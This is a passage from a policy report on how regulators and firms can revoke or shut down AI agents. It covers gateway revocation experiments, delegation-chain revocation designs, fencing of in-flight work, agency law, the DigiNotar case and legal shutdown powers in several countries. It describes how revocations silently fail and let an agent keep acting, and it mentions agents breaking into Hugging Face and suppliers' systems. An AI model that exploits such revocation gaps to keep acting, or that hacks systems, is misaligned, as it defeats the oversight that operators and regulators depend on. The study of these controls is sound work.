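In the earlier example of one harmful agent and a four-hour review, a 15-minute delay raises the threshold only from 2.4% to 2.6%. If the review and the wrongful suspension each took 20 minutes, the same delay would raise it to about 9%. If the authority could finish its review in 15 minutes, suspending first would prevent no harm.

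### A revocation that does not arrive

Large organisations often put gateways between their agents and their tools. Each gateway stores a record of what an agent may do and checks calls against it. A revocation has to reach all of them. Liu and colleagues break its journey into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. It queues a message about it.
3. A receiving system acknowledges the message.
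4. That system checks and stores the message.
5. Every gateway starts refusing the agent and confirms this.
6. During a set period afterwards, none of the actions that the revocation should have stopped takes effect.

A company could honestly report success at any of the first four stages while the agent went on working. Liu and colleagues demonstrated this with eight gateways on rented servers and two receiving systems, each of which passed messages on to four gateways. They sent 225 calls after each revocation. When everything worked, the gateways refused all 225. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiving system and its four gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways let through all 112 calls they received, and each call wrote a file or a database entry. This happened in all 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of servers.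 Once the researchers removed the block, the gateways refused all calls again.

The figure is 112 out of 225, or about half, because the researchers cut off half the gateways. It measures the effect of this fault when it occurs. As Liu and colleagues make clear, nobody knows how often that happens in real deployments.

They also tested a live agent, which ran on a small OpenAI model from 2025 and chose its own next step in ten file and database tasks. They revoked its authority after its first call. In 20 runs with a working revocation, it made 31 more calls in total, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs where the revocation got stuck, it made 344 more calls, which all went through and made 145 changes to files or databases. The agent passed the benchmark's own test of success in only 4 of 60 runs, so the experiment is better evidence about gateways than about what a capable agent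 would do with the extra time.

If a regulator orders a provider to "revoke" an agent's credentials, the provider may believe it has complied once it has sent the revocation message. The order should include a request for confirmation from each gateway and for records of what the agent tried to do afterwards. Even confirmations may not be enough to show that revocation is complete. Liu and colleagues scripted eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. Treating a stored message as proof of completion gave seven false reports of success, and relying on the gateways' confirmations gave five.

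### Sub-agents that answer to two principals

The furniture maker's purchasing and sales agents have both authorised the same price checker. If the company withdraws purchasing's grant, simple software revokes everything further down the chain, so sales loses the price checker even though its own grant still stands. *VERA* calls this over-revocation. The opposite mistake can happen when a chain crosses into another company. If only purchasing had authorised the price checker, and the price checker used another company's currency converter, withdrawing purchasing's grant should stop both. Software that tracks only the furniture maker's own agents would miss the converter.

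*VERA*'s rule is that an agent loses its authority only if every route from a principal to that agent used the withdrawn link. In symbols, the agents that should stop are

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where G is the whole network of grants, e is the withdrawn link, and reach(G) is the set of agents that have an unbroken route from some principal. The backslash means "without". To apply the rule, software lists every agent that has authority, removes the link, and makes the list again. The agents missing from the new list are the ones to stop.

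An official override may well withdraw several links at once, and software that handles them one at a time can miss agents that should lose their authority. Suppose an authority orders the firm to withdraw the grants from both purchasing and sales. If the software checks each grant separately, it finds each time that the price checker still has authority from the other department, so it revokes nothing. In almost 40,000 simulated withdrawals of two to four links, handling the links one at a time missed at least one agent about 21% of the time. Removing all the links before making the new list avoids this.

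*VERA* tests its design on 500 recorded runs of 25 scripted workflows built with LangGraph, a toolkit for multi-agent systems, withdrawing 1,960 links one by one. Revoking everything further down the chain stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and revoking only within one company did so in 49%. The paper's design was right every time, but the paper's own rule defined the right answer. The more useful finding is how often ordinary methods depart from that rule. In 320 cases, a shared agent still had authority from another source, and revoking everything further down the chain stopped it every time.

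*VERA*, a preprint that shares two authors with the gateway study, covers only who should lose authority and leaves delivering the revocation to other systems. Its rule also assumes that permission from either principal is enough. Where two principals must both agree, as with a payment that needs two signatures, losing either one's permission should end the agent's authority. Surapani and colleagues note that real delegation branches and merges in this way. According to South, no popular protocol supports agents that serve several users with different permissions.

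An authority should leave a shared agent running only if the problem lies with one of its principals. Suppose the purchasing and sales departments share an agent that checks prices. If purchasing has been misusing it, sales should keep it. But if the agent itself is breaking into suppliers' systems, the authority should cancel all of its credentials, including any that sales granted.

### Work already in progress

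At 11.55 the purchasing agent places an order in the timber merchant's queue and reserves a delivery slot. At noon the firm cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and sees the program close. At 12.10 the merchant's system takes the order from the queue and processes it without checking the token again.

Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that cancelling a task is only a request under the Model Context Protocol and the Agent2Agent protocol, the main standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other. The other system may be too far along to stop. Revoking a token may not stop everything the agent started either, because the agent may already have used the token to create other credentials, scheduled jobs or half-finished transactions that no longer depend on it.

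Zhu and Wang aim for a state they call root-scoped authorization quiescence, in which nothing more can take effect under one principal's withdrawn authority. To reach it, the issuer first stops all new grants under that authority. Each system that could carry out an action then installs a "fence", a rule that refuses anything relying on the withdrawn authority. The systems also account for every action they accepted before the fence was installed and every message still in transit between them. Shared work may continue only if it switches explicitly to another principal's authority. If any evidence is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

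Their test had 17 scripted cases and involved no real outside company. An action that was already scheduled still went through in two cases where the software only cancelled the task, and in one where it stopped new grants but installed no fence. In the four comparable cases with a fence, the system refused the action. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that their software works as designed, but very little evidence about how banks or merchants would cope with it.

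The design, which also comes from a preprint, needs every system involved to take part. A merchant whose software can't install a fence or report what it has accepted makes the whole result indeterminate, and a principal trying to evade a regulator would look for such merchants. The design also doesn't undo completed actions, so if the oak left the yard at 11.58, it is still on its way.

### Who pays for a deal made after revocation?

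A firm can have to pay for an order its agent placed after losing its authority, because the law distinguishes actual authority from apparent (or ostensible) authority. Actual authority is what the principal has given the agent, and apparent authority is what outsiders reasonably infer from the principal's behavior. Revocation ends actual authority but may leave apparent authority in place.

Blycha and colleagues cite the English case of *Drew v Nunn* (1879). A man had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. He became insane, which ended her actual authority, but she went on ordering and the trader, who didn't know, went on supplying. When the husband recovered he refused to pay, and the court held him liable. The case resembles a regulatory override more closely than an ordinary dismissal does, because the agent's authority ended without any decision by the principal.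 If courts apply the same rule to software, a furniture maker whose agent was suspended by an official might have to pay for the 100 orders that got through before the merchant refreshed its list, even though the furniture maker opposed the suspension and didn't cause the delay.

Freezing a payment token doesn't by itself cancel the firm's instruction to buy oak. If the agent then orders on credit from a merchant that doesn't check credentials, the firm may owe the money because it never withdrew the agent's authority. A law that lets officials revoke credentials should therefore specify whether revocation also ends the agent's legal authority, when outsiders count as having notice, and who bears any losses until then.

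Blycha and colleagues offer a partial answer in their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a design for registering agents and tying them to contracts that software can enforce. When a principal revokes an agent, AULA would send the revocation to everyone who deals with that agent, so that their software refuses the agent. The contract between the parties could provide that this counts as notice. For people who haven't signed such a contract, Blycha and colleagues accept that only legislation can settle whether it does. Anyone the message hasn't reached could keep relying on the agent's credential until it expires, so the same window of exposure remains.

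AULA gives regulators a small and loosely defined role. The "binding authority" whose decision can trigger a revocation could be a court or regulator, but the list of triggers doesn't name the bodies that qualify. Any notice periods in the parties' contract would run before a revocation took effect, which could delay an emergency order unless the contract made an exception. A government could run or accredit the register of agents, but the register would record a revocation only after a separate control system had sent it out. A regulator that ran only the register would therefore learn that an agent had stopped but could not stop it. It would have more influence over who takes part in a regulated activity, since it could require registration, and the registrar could refuse people whose agents had lost their registration before.

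AULA is also a preprint. Blycha and colleagues describe its protections as design claims, haven't finished the technical specification and are still waiting for simulation results.

### DigiNotar and the cost of distrusting an issuer

All of these mechanisms assume that the issuer is honest and knows which credentials it has issued. In 2011, DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, turned out not to know which certificates it had issued. It issued certificates for many websites, including those of the Dutch government, and browsers trusted any site that presented one.

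An intruder got into DigiNotar's systems in June and began making false certificates. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, counted 531. One of them, created on 10 July, allowed its holder to impersonate Google's websites, including Gmail. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. Online checks didn't catch the Google certificate, because DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any certificate not on its list of revoked certificates.

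The false certificate was discovered in late August, when a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the issuers Google used. Fox-IT found that by then computers at about 300,000 internet addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, had encountered the certificate, so somebody had probably been reading those people's email.

DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, but its records were incomplete and nobody could be sure there were no others. Google, Mozilla and Microsoft therefore began to change their software to reject all DigiNotar certificates. Mozilla at first made an exception for the Dutch government's certificates, at the government's request. Early on 3 September, the interior minister, Piet Hein Donner, announced that the government too had lost confidence in DigiNotar and was taking over its operations. He said the state could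 not guarantee the security of its own websites. Mozilla then dropped the exception.

DigiNotar's legitimate customers all had to get new certificates from another issuer, even though nobody had misused most of their old ones. Until they replaced them, visitors to their websites saw security warnings. Automated connections between computer systems were at greater risk, because no person was there to click past a warning and the connection could fail. The Dutch government asked Microsoft to delay its update in the Netherlands for a week, and Microsoft agreed. This gave public bodies time to replace their certificates, but it left Dutch users of Microsoft's software exposed for longer.

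A regulator could face the same problem with an issuer of AI agent credentials. If an intruder had been creating false credentials and the issuer couldn't identify them all, revoking the known ones would leave the rest working. Rejecting every credential from that issuer would stop thousands of agents that had done nothing wrong. Delaying that rejection for a week would help those agents' owners, but it would also help the intruder. The Dutch had an advantage because other issuers could supply replacements.

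Private browser makers made the decision that mattered within days, because their browsers checked the certificates. The Dutch telecoms regulator, OPTA, ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of certificates for legally recognised electronic signatures on 14 September, about two weeks after the browser makers began to act. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September. OPTA could act because Dutch law already required such issuers to register. Similar registers for issuers of AI agents' credentials are still proposals.

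## Which existing laws let an authority stop an AI system?

Officials in Europe, the United States, Britain and China can already stop some AI services under laws on product safety, personal data, consumer protection and foreign threats. Legislators wrote most of these laws for companies and products, so an official who wants to stop one firm's agent has to show that one of them applies. The closest existing power to revoking an agent's credentials comes from the European law that replaced the one OPTA used against DigiNotar.

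### Europe's law on trusted issuers

The eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which the European Union amended in 2024, covers companies that issue certificates for electronic signatures, company seals and websites. An issuer that passes an audit can obtain "qualified" status, and a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. Each member state publishes a signed list of its qualified issuers, and software uses the list to determine which signatures to treat as qualified.

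If a qualified issuer breaks the rules, the national supervisor orders it under Article 20 to fix the problem, usually by a deadline. If the issuer doesn't comply and the failure is serious enough, the supervisor withdraws its qualified status without needing its consent, and the list is updated. Countries may also allow a signature certificate to be suspended for a stated period instead of revoked.

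By the end of 2026, member states must also offer digital identity wallets, apps in which people and companies keep official credentials. If a security breach makes a country's wallets unreliable, the country must suspend them without undue delay under Article 5e and inform users and relying parties. If nobody has fixed the problem within three months, the country must withdraw the wallets and revoke their validity.

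These rules would do little about a misbehaving purchasing agent. Article 20 punishes the issuer's failings, so a furniture maker could lose the benefit of its certificate because of the issuer's conduct but not its agent's. The wallet rules likewise deal with broken wallets rather than dishonest holders. An agent that works with a model-access key and a merchant's login has no qualified certificate for a supervisor to act on. Legislators could still copy the mechanisms, particularly the public list that relying parties' software already reads and the three-month limit on leaving a suspension unresolved.

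### Unsafe products and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as products, and each member state has market surveillance authorities that can take them off the market much as they would other faulty products. *Article 79*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires an authority to evaluate whether a system complies with the Act if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system doesn't comply, the authority orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must itself ban or restrict the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.

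"Operator" includes a firm that uses an AI system as well as the firm that supplies it, so the order could go to the furniture maker. For a running agent, a recall matters more than a withdrawal, because the Act defines a recall to include disabling a system that customers already have, while a withdrawal only stops further supply.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) gives these authorities their general powers. They can require an operator to destroy a product or otherwise make it "inoperable". If nothing else will remove a serious risk, they can order online content about the product to be removed, and if that order fails, they can require internet companies to restrict access to the site or app. An authority could use this last power against an agent that people reach through a website, even if the operator ignored its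 orders.

The ordinary procedure is slow. The operator normally has at least 10 working days to be heard before an order, and may have another 15 to obey it. That makes five weeks, not counting the evaluation. In that time, the agent in the earlier example would take about a million actions at 20 a minute. In an urgent case, the authority can hear the operator after issuing the order and set a much shorter deadline, but Article 79 still requires it to evaluate the system first.

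A ban also begins in one country. If neither the Commission nor another member state's authority objects within three months, the ban counts as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 81* gives the Commission six months from the original notification to settle a dispute. For practices that the Act prohibits outright, the limits are 30 days to object and 60 days to settle the dispute.

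### Dangerous but compliant

Article 79 leaves an important gap for agents because an authority must find that a system breaks the Act as well as that it is dangerous. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, an authority that notifies other countries of a ban must indicate whether the cause was a prohibited practice, a high-risk system's failure to meet its requirements, a defect in the technical standards, or a breach of the Act's transparency rules. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in certain regulated products. Buying screws is not a listed use, and a purchasing agent that breaks into suppliers' computers could do serious damage without breaking any rule in the AI Act.

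Article 82 closes this gap for high-risk systems. An authority that finds such a system compliant but still dangerous must require the operator to deal with the danger, according to the wording reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk*. Article 80 lets authorities act against a provider that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. Neither article covers an agent that really isn't high-risk.

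The 2019 regulation may help instead. Its Article 19 requires authorities to ensure that products presenting a serious risk are withdrawn or recalled if nothing else will remove the risk, and it doesn't require a separate finding of non-compliance. But the drafters had products like flammable toys in mind, and it is unclear whether a court would accept an agent's hacking as a product risk of that kind.

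### What the Omnibus changed

The gap is especially wide for now because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for listed uses, which were due in August 2026, will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market when the relevant rules take effect will be exempt unless their designs change significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

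The Omnibus did not change the procedure in Articles 79 to 82. Since 2 August 2026, authorities have therefore been able to stop AI systems, but only for a few kinds of breach. The postponement covers even the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so Article 82 probably does not apply to any system yet. For now, the surest ground for an order is a prohibited practice. Since 2 December 2026, prohibited practices have included supplying systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. They also include supplying systems that foreseeably produce such material because their providers lack reasonable safeguards.

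Article 14 of the Act, another of the postponed rules, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, read this to mean that an agent breaks the Act if no human can stop it, whether or not anyone has attacked it. But the button is for the firm using the system, and Article 14 gives regulators no access to it. A regulator could at most order the firm to press it, or penalise a provider that never supplied one. Article 26, also postponed, will require firms to suspend a high-risk system themselves if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

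The Omnibus also moved some of the authority to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the furniture maker subscribes to a purchasing agent that OpenAI has built on its own model, the AI Office supervises OpenAI, while a national authority still supervises the furniture maker. If the furniture maker built the agent itself on a rented model, the national authority supervises the agent and the Commission supervises the model.

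In its own area, the AI Office has the same powers as national authorities, including the power to order an operator to make a system inoperable. It can begin an investigation on reasonable suspicion, but it must notify the national authority concerned before it restricts or recalls a system in that authority's country. An operator that ignores its orders faces periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. A national authority can also ask the AI Office to act, but the Office may take up to four months to say whether it will. That is far too long for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted three days.

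### Withdrawing a model

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* covers general-purpose models, such as the language models that agents use to reason. The Commission may "request" a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that doesn't carry out a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

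Article 93 oddly sets a more specific condition for requesting mitigation than for requesting a recall, which does much more damage to the provider and its customers. The Commission can request measures to mitigate a systemic risk only after an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but it can request a recall if the request is "necessary and appropriate". The general European principle of proportionality would still apply, and a court would presumably expect good evidence, but a provider can't tell from Article 93 what evidence would be enough.

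Article 93 does not contain a timetable. The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can close the matter by making a provider's promises binding. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes draft rules on how the Commission would evaluate models and conduct proceedings that could lead to fines. These rules would make the process more predictable, but probably not faster.

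Owners who had done nothing wrong but whose agents stopped because of a recall under Article 93 could expect little compensation from the provider. Mondaq quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which let the company suspend its service where the law prohibits it, without liability for the customer's losses.

Articles 79 and 93 probably wouldn't have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them in internal tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. An official could argue that breaking into a real company meets that description, but the exception seems meant for trials that a developer has planned.

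According to a July 2026 Mondaq article, the European power over high-risk systems is new, and it is unclear how it would work if a system were hosted outside the Union but caused harm inside it. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must publish any decision that finds a company in breach or makes its commitments binding. Article 93 itself does not require similar publication of requests about models.

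### Italy, ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given European data protection authorities a faster power since 2018. Under Article 58(2)(f), they can limit or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used this power twice against well-known chatbots, with very different results.

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, produced inaccurate statements about people and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT for people in Italy without processing their data, so it blocked access from Italy the next day, even though the Garante hadn't ordered it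 to switch the chatbot off.

On 11 April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to do to get the order lifted. The company published more information, gave people a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after a suspension of about four weeks. Users outside Italy had kept the service throughout. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine for the original breaches. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

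On 30 January 2025, the Garante ordered two companies behind DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to stop processing Italians' data immediately. Two days earlier, it had asked them what data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, which the Garante found wholly insufficient. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores before the order, but the press reported that its website still worked in Italy afterward.

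OpenAI had a reason to negotiate because it wanted its Italian customers back. DeepSeek's owners denied that the Garante had any authority over them. They had also published the weights of their R1 model, the numbers that make it work, so anyone could download and run it. An order about how two Chinese companies handle personal data does not affect a copy running on a furniture maker's own server.

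Under the GDPR, Italy's data protection authority has less freedom to act against OpenAI than it had in 2023. OpenAI had no European headquarters then, so any national authority could act alone. Since February 2024, OpenAI has provided its European services through an Irish company, so the Irish authority now takes the lead. The Italian authority can still act alone in an urgent case, but only within Italy and for up to three months.

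The GDPR's larger limitation is that it covers only the processing of personal data. The Garante could act against an agent that was copying patients' records, but an agent that overloads a power company's servers may not be processing personal data. Even if it were, an order under the GDPR would have to be based on how the agent handled that data, which is incidental to the danger.

### Consumer protection and court orders in the United States

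The United States has no general federal law that lets a regulator recall an AI system. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest in ordinary cases, because it can act against most companies for unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits.

Some Federal Trade Commission settlements have required companies to delete or stop using AI systems. In 2021 the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. Like the furniture maker, Rite Aid was using technology it had bought from other companies.

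An agency can also reverse these orders when the politics change. In 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, an AI writing service, from selling a tool for generating reviews. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set the order aside, partly because it now thought the order burdened AI innovation.

An FTC case can take months or years, but the FTC can ask a federal court for an injunction in the meantime. The court can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable injury. Such an order normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. It binds the defendant and anyone who has notice of it and is acting in concert with the defendant. This could include a provider that knowingly kept an attacking agent running, but probably not a merchant that failed to check a token.

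Bank supervisors can act faster still. If a bank's unsafe practice threatens its finances or its depositors, a supervisor can issue a temporary order that takes effect when the bank receives it, and the bank has ten days to ask a court to set it aside. A supervisor could use such an order to stop an agent that was emptying accounts, but would have less guidance on what counts as running an agent unsafely. According to Guda and colleagues, the American supervisors' new guidance on banks' model risk, issued in April 2026, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are changing so quickly.

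The FBI has sometimes removed software from private computers without their owners' agreement. In 2021 a Texas court authorised it to delete web shells, small programs that give hackers remote access, from hundreds of servers running Microsoft's email software, and it did so without telling the owners first. This is the nearest American example of an authority stopping a program directly instead of ordering someone else to. But hackers had planted those programs, and the owners presumably wanted them gone. Such a warrant is much harder to justify for an agent that the owner installed and wants to keep.

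### Emergency powers that depend on a foreign threat

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. No court has to approve the order beforehand, so it can take effect at once.

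The Commerce Department has rules, based partly on this Act, for technology from countries it regards as foreign adversaries. In June 2024 it used them against Kaspersky, a Russian company whose antivirus software ran on many American computers. Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers on 20 July and stop providing updates on 29 September. Existing customers could legally keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Commerce could similarly restrict a Chinese company's model. Any agent that relied on the company's servers would then stop, but a copy of the model already on an American company's own computers would keep working.

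These powers would be hard to use against a furniture maker in Ohio that uses a model from California. The Act also exempts personal communications and informational materials. In 2020 federal judges relied on those exemptions to block the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok. A company could argue that its chatbot's answers are informational materials too. The argument is weaker for an agent that makes payments or breaks into computers. Export control law, which Commerce used against two Claude models in June 2026, doesn't require a declared emergency.

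The Defense Production Act does not expressly let the government shut down an AI system. It lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities, and make companies put defence contracts ahead of other work. A president might claim that the allocation power covers giving a developer's data centres to someone else, which would stop the models running there, but that would be a strained use of a law about production. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act for the opposite purpose, to force Anthropic to supply its models on the government's terms.

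### State laws on frontier AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not give the state power to shut down an AI system. The largest developers must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. An earlier California bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

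New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also does not expressly allow officials to order a model to be shut down.

Reports under these laws could still help an authority use its powers under another law. If a developer tells California within 24 hours that its agents are attacking hospitals, the attorney general can ask a court for an injunction under the state's law against unfair business practices. But the court, not the official who receives the report, would decide whether to stop the agents.

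### Britain

Britain has no AI statute of its own, but it does have several older powers that could stop an AI system in particular circumstances.

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 resembles the law that the United States used against Claude. Mondaq notes that the Act and the orders made under it don't mention AI, but cover software and technology with both civilian and military uses. These laws are meant to keep dangerous technology from leaving Britain, so they wouldn't directly stop a British company from using a British model at home, though they could cause trouble for a company with staff abroad.

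The data protection regulator can order a company to stop processing personal data, and in an urgent case the order can take effect after 24 hours. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with an online service that breaks the Online Safety Act 2023, or to order internet providers and app stores to block it. These court orders are a good model for acting through intermediaries, but the Act covers social media, search and pornography rather than agents in general.

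The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations almost at once if an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and existing laws aren't enough. The regulations can prohibit specified activities and allow the state to confiscate property, so ministers could probably use them to shut a data centre. They lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The government didn't use this power even during the Covid pandemic, which suggests it wouldn't use it to stop a rogue purchasing agent.

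### A Chinese rule on suspending services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, state the power to suspend more directly than most Western laws do. If no other law provides a punishment for a breach, Article 21 allows the authorities to warn the provider and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The article doesn't require court approval or limit how long the suspension can last.

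The Measures apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China, so they cover a public chatbot but not a model that a company uses only internally. Providers must follow controls on political content, such as a ban on material that incites subversion of state power, so an official could suspend a service for what it writes as well as for harm it does. If a foreign service breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the national internet regulator to arrange for other bodies to take technical measures, which in practice would mean blocking access.

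### The powers compared

Several of these powers would let an authority stop a furniture maker's agent if it broke the relevant rule. The eIDAS rules deal directly with credentials, but only those of approved issuers and wallets. The AI Act lets authorities disable a particular system, but usually only for breaching the Act. Data protection, banking and emergency orders can take effect within a day or so, but each applies to only some agents or some dangers.

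| Power | Who acts, and against whom | Finding needed | Speed | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eIDAS, Article 20 | National supervisor, against a qualified issuer | A serious breach that the issuer has not put right | By the supervisor's deadline | The issuer's status, and indirectly its credentials |
| eIDAS, Article 5e | Member state, against the wallets it provides | A breach that makes the wallets unreliable | Without undue delay | All the affected wallets |
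| AI Act, Articles 79 and 82 | National authority or AI Office, against a supplier or user | Danger plus a breach of the Act; for high-risk systems, danger can be enough | Evaluation, then up to 15 working days to obey | An AI system, including an agent |
| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission, against a model provider | A recall must be "necessary and appropriate" | No set time | A model |
| GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Data protection authority, against a company handling personal data | A breach of data protection law, or an urgent threat to people's rights | Can be immediate | Use of personal data, and so often a whole service |
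| FTC orders and injunctions | FTC or a court, against most companies | An unfair or deceptive practice | Days with an emergency court order, otherwise months or years | A company's conduct, sometimes its models |
| US bank supervisors' temporary orders | Supervisor, against a bank | An unsafe practice or breach that threatens the bank or its depositors | Immediate | The bank's use of an agent |
| US emergency economic powers | President or Commerce Department, against foreign-linked business | A serious threat from abroad | Immediate in principle; months for Kaspersky | Sales, services and updates |
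| Defense Production Act | President, against a company | A national defence need | Not applicable | No express shutdown power |
| California and New York frontier laws | State officials, against large developers | A breach of safety-plan or reporting duties | Not applicable | Penalties on the company; no express shutdown power |
| UK data protection order | Regulator, against a company handling personal data | A breach of data protection law | 24 hours if urgent | Use of personal data |
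| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers, against anyone | A grave emergency that existing laws can't meet | Almost immediate | Potentially agents, models and data centres |
| China's generative AI measures, Article 21 | Government authorities, against a provider | A serious breach, or refusal to correct one | No set time | A public AI service |

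## What happened when the US government restricted two Claude models in June 2026?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released two versions of its most powerful model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to anyone and had safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of approved organisations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses. Three days later, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch both models off worldwide. Although the order was about models rather than agents, every agent that ran on either model lost access to it.

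### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic received the letter at 5.21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. In it, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

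American citizens and permanent residents were still free to use both models, but Anthropic couldn't tell which users they were. The R Street Institute, which opposed the order, points out that customers register with an email address, are not asked their nationality, and can easily disguise which country they are in. Within hours, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 at a list of approved organisations. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards,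 came back first. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models.

| Period | Who needed a licence | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 June | Any foreign national, for either model | Neither model |
| 26–30 June | The same, except for Mythos 5 at approved organisations and among Anthropic's foreign staff | Mythos 5 at approved organisations only |
| From 30 June | Nobody | Fable 5 from 1 July, and Mythos 5 for Anthropic's approved partners |

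Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), an entry in a public register of policy changes, lists the same start and end dates, but its source for the start date is Anthropic's announcement.

The government had no technical means to stop the models itself, but it didn't need any because the provider obeyed the order the same evening. The models would have been much harder to stop if the provider had fought the order in court before complying, or had already published their weights.

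### A letter to one company

Commerce normally controls exports through public rules that list goods, technologies and destinations. It can also require a single company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It doesn't publish the letters, but public rules often follow them.

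Lutnick's letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed. It also explained how to apply for a licence, which Anthropic could do through Commerce's ordinary online portal, according to Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On paper, then, this was a reversible suspension, but it would last indefinitely, until Commerce sent another letter.

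Commerce didn't publish this letter either. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June and Bloomberg published it the next day, so the legal grounds are now public. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets Commerce require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.
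- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

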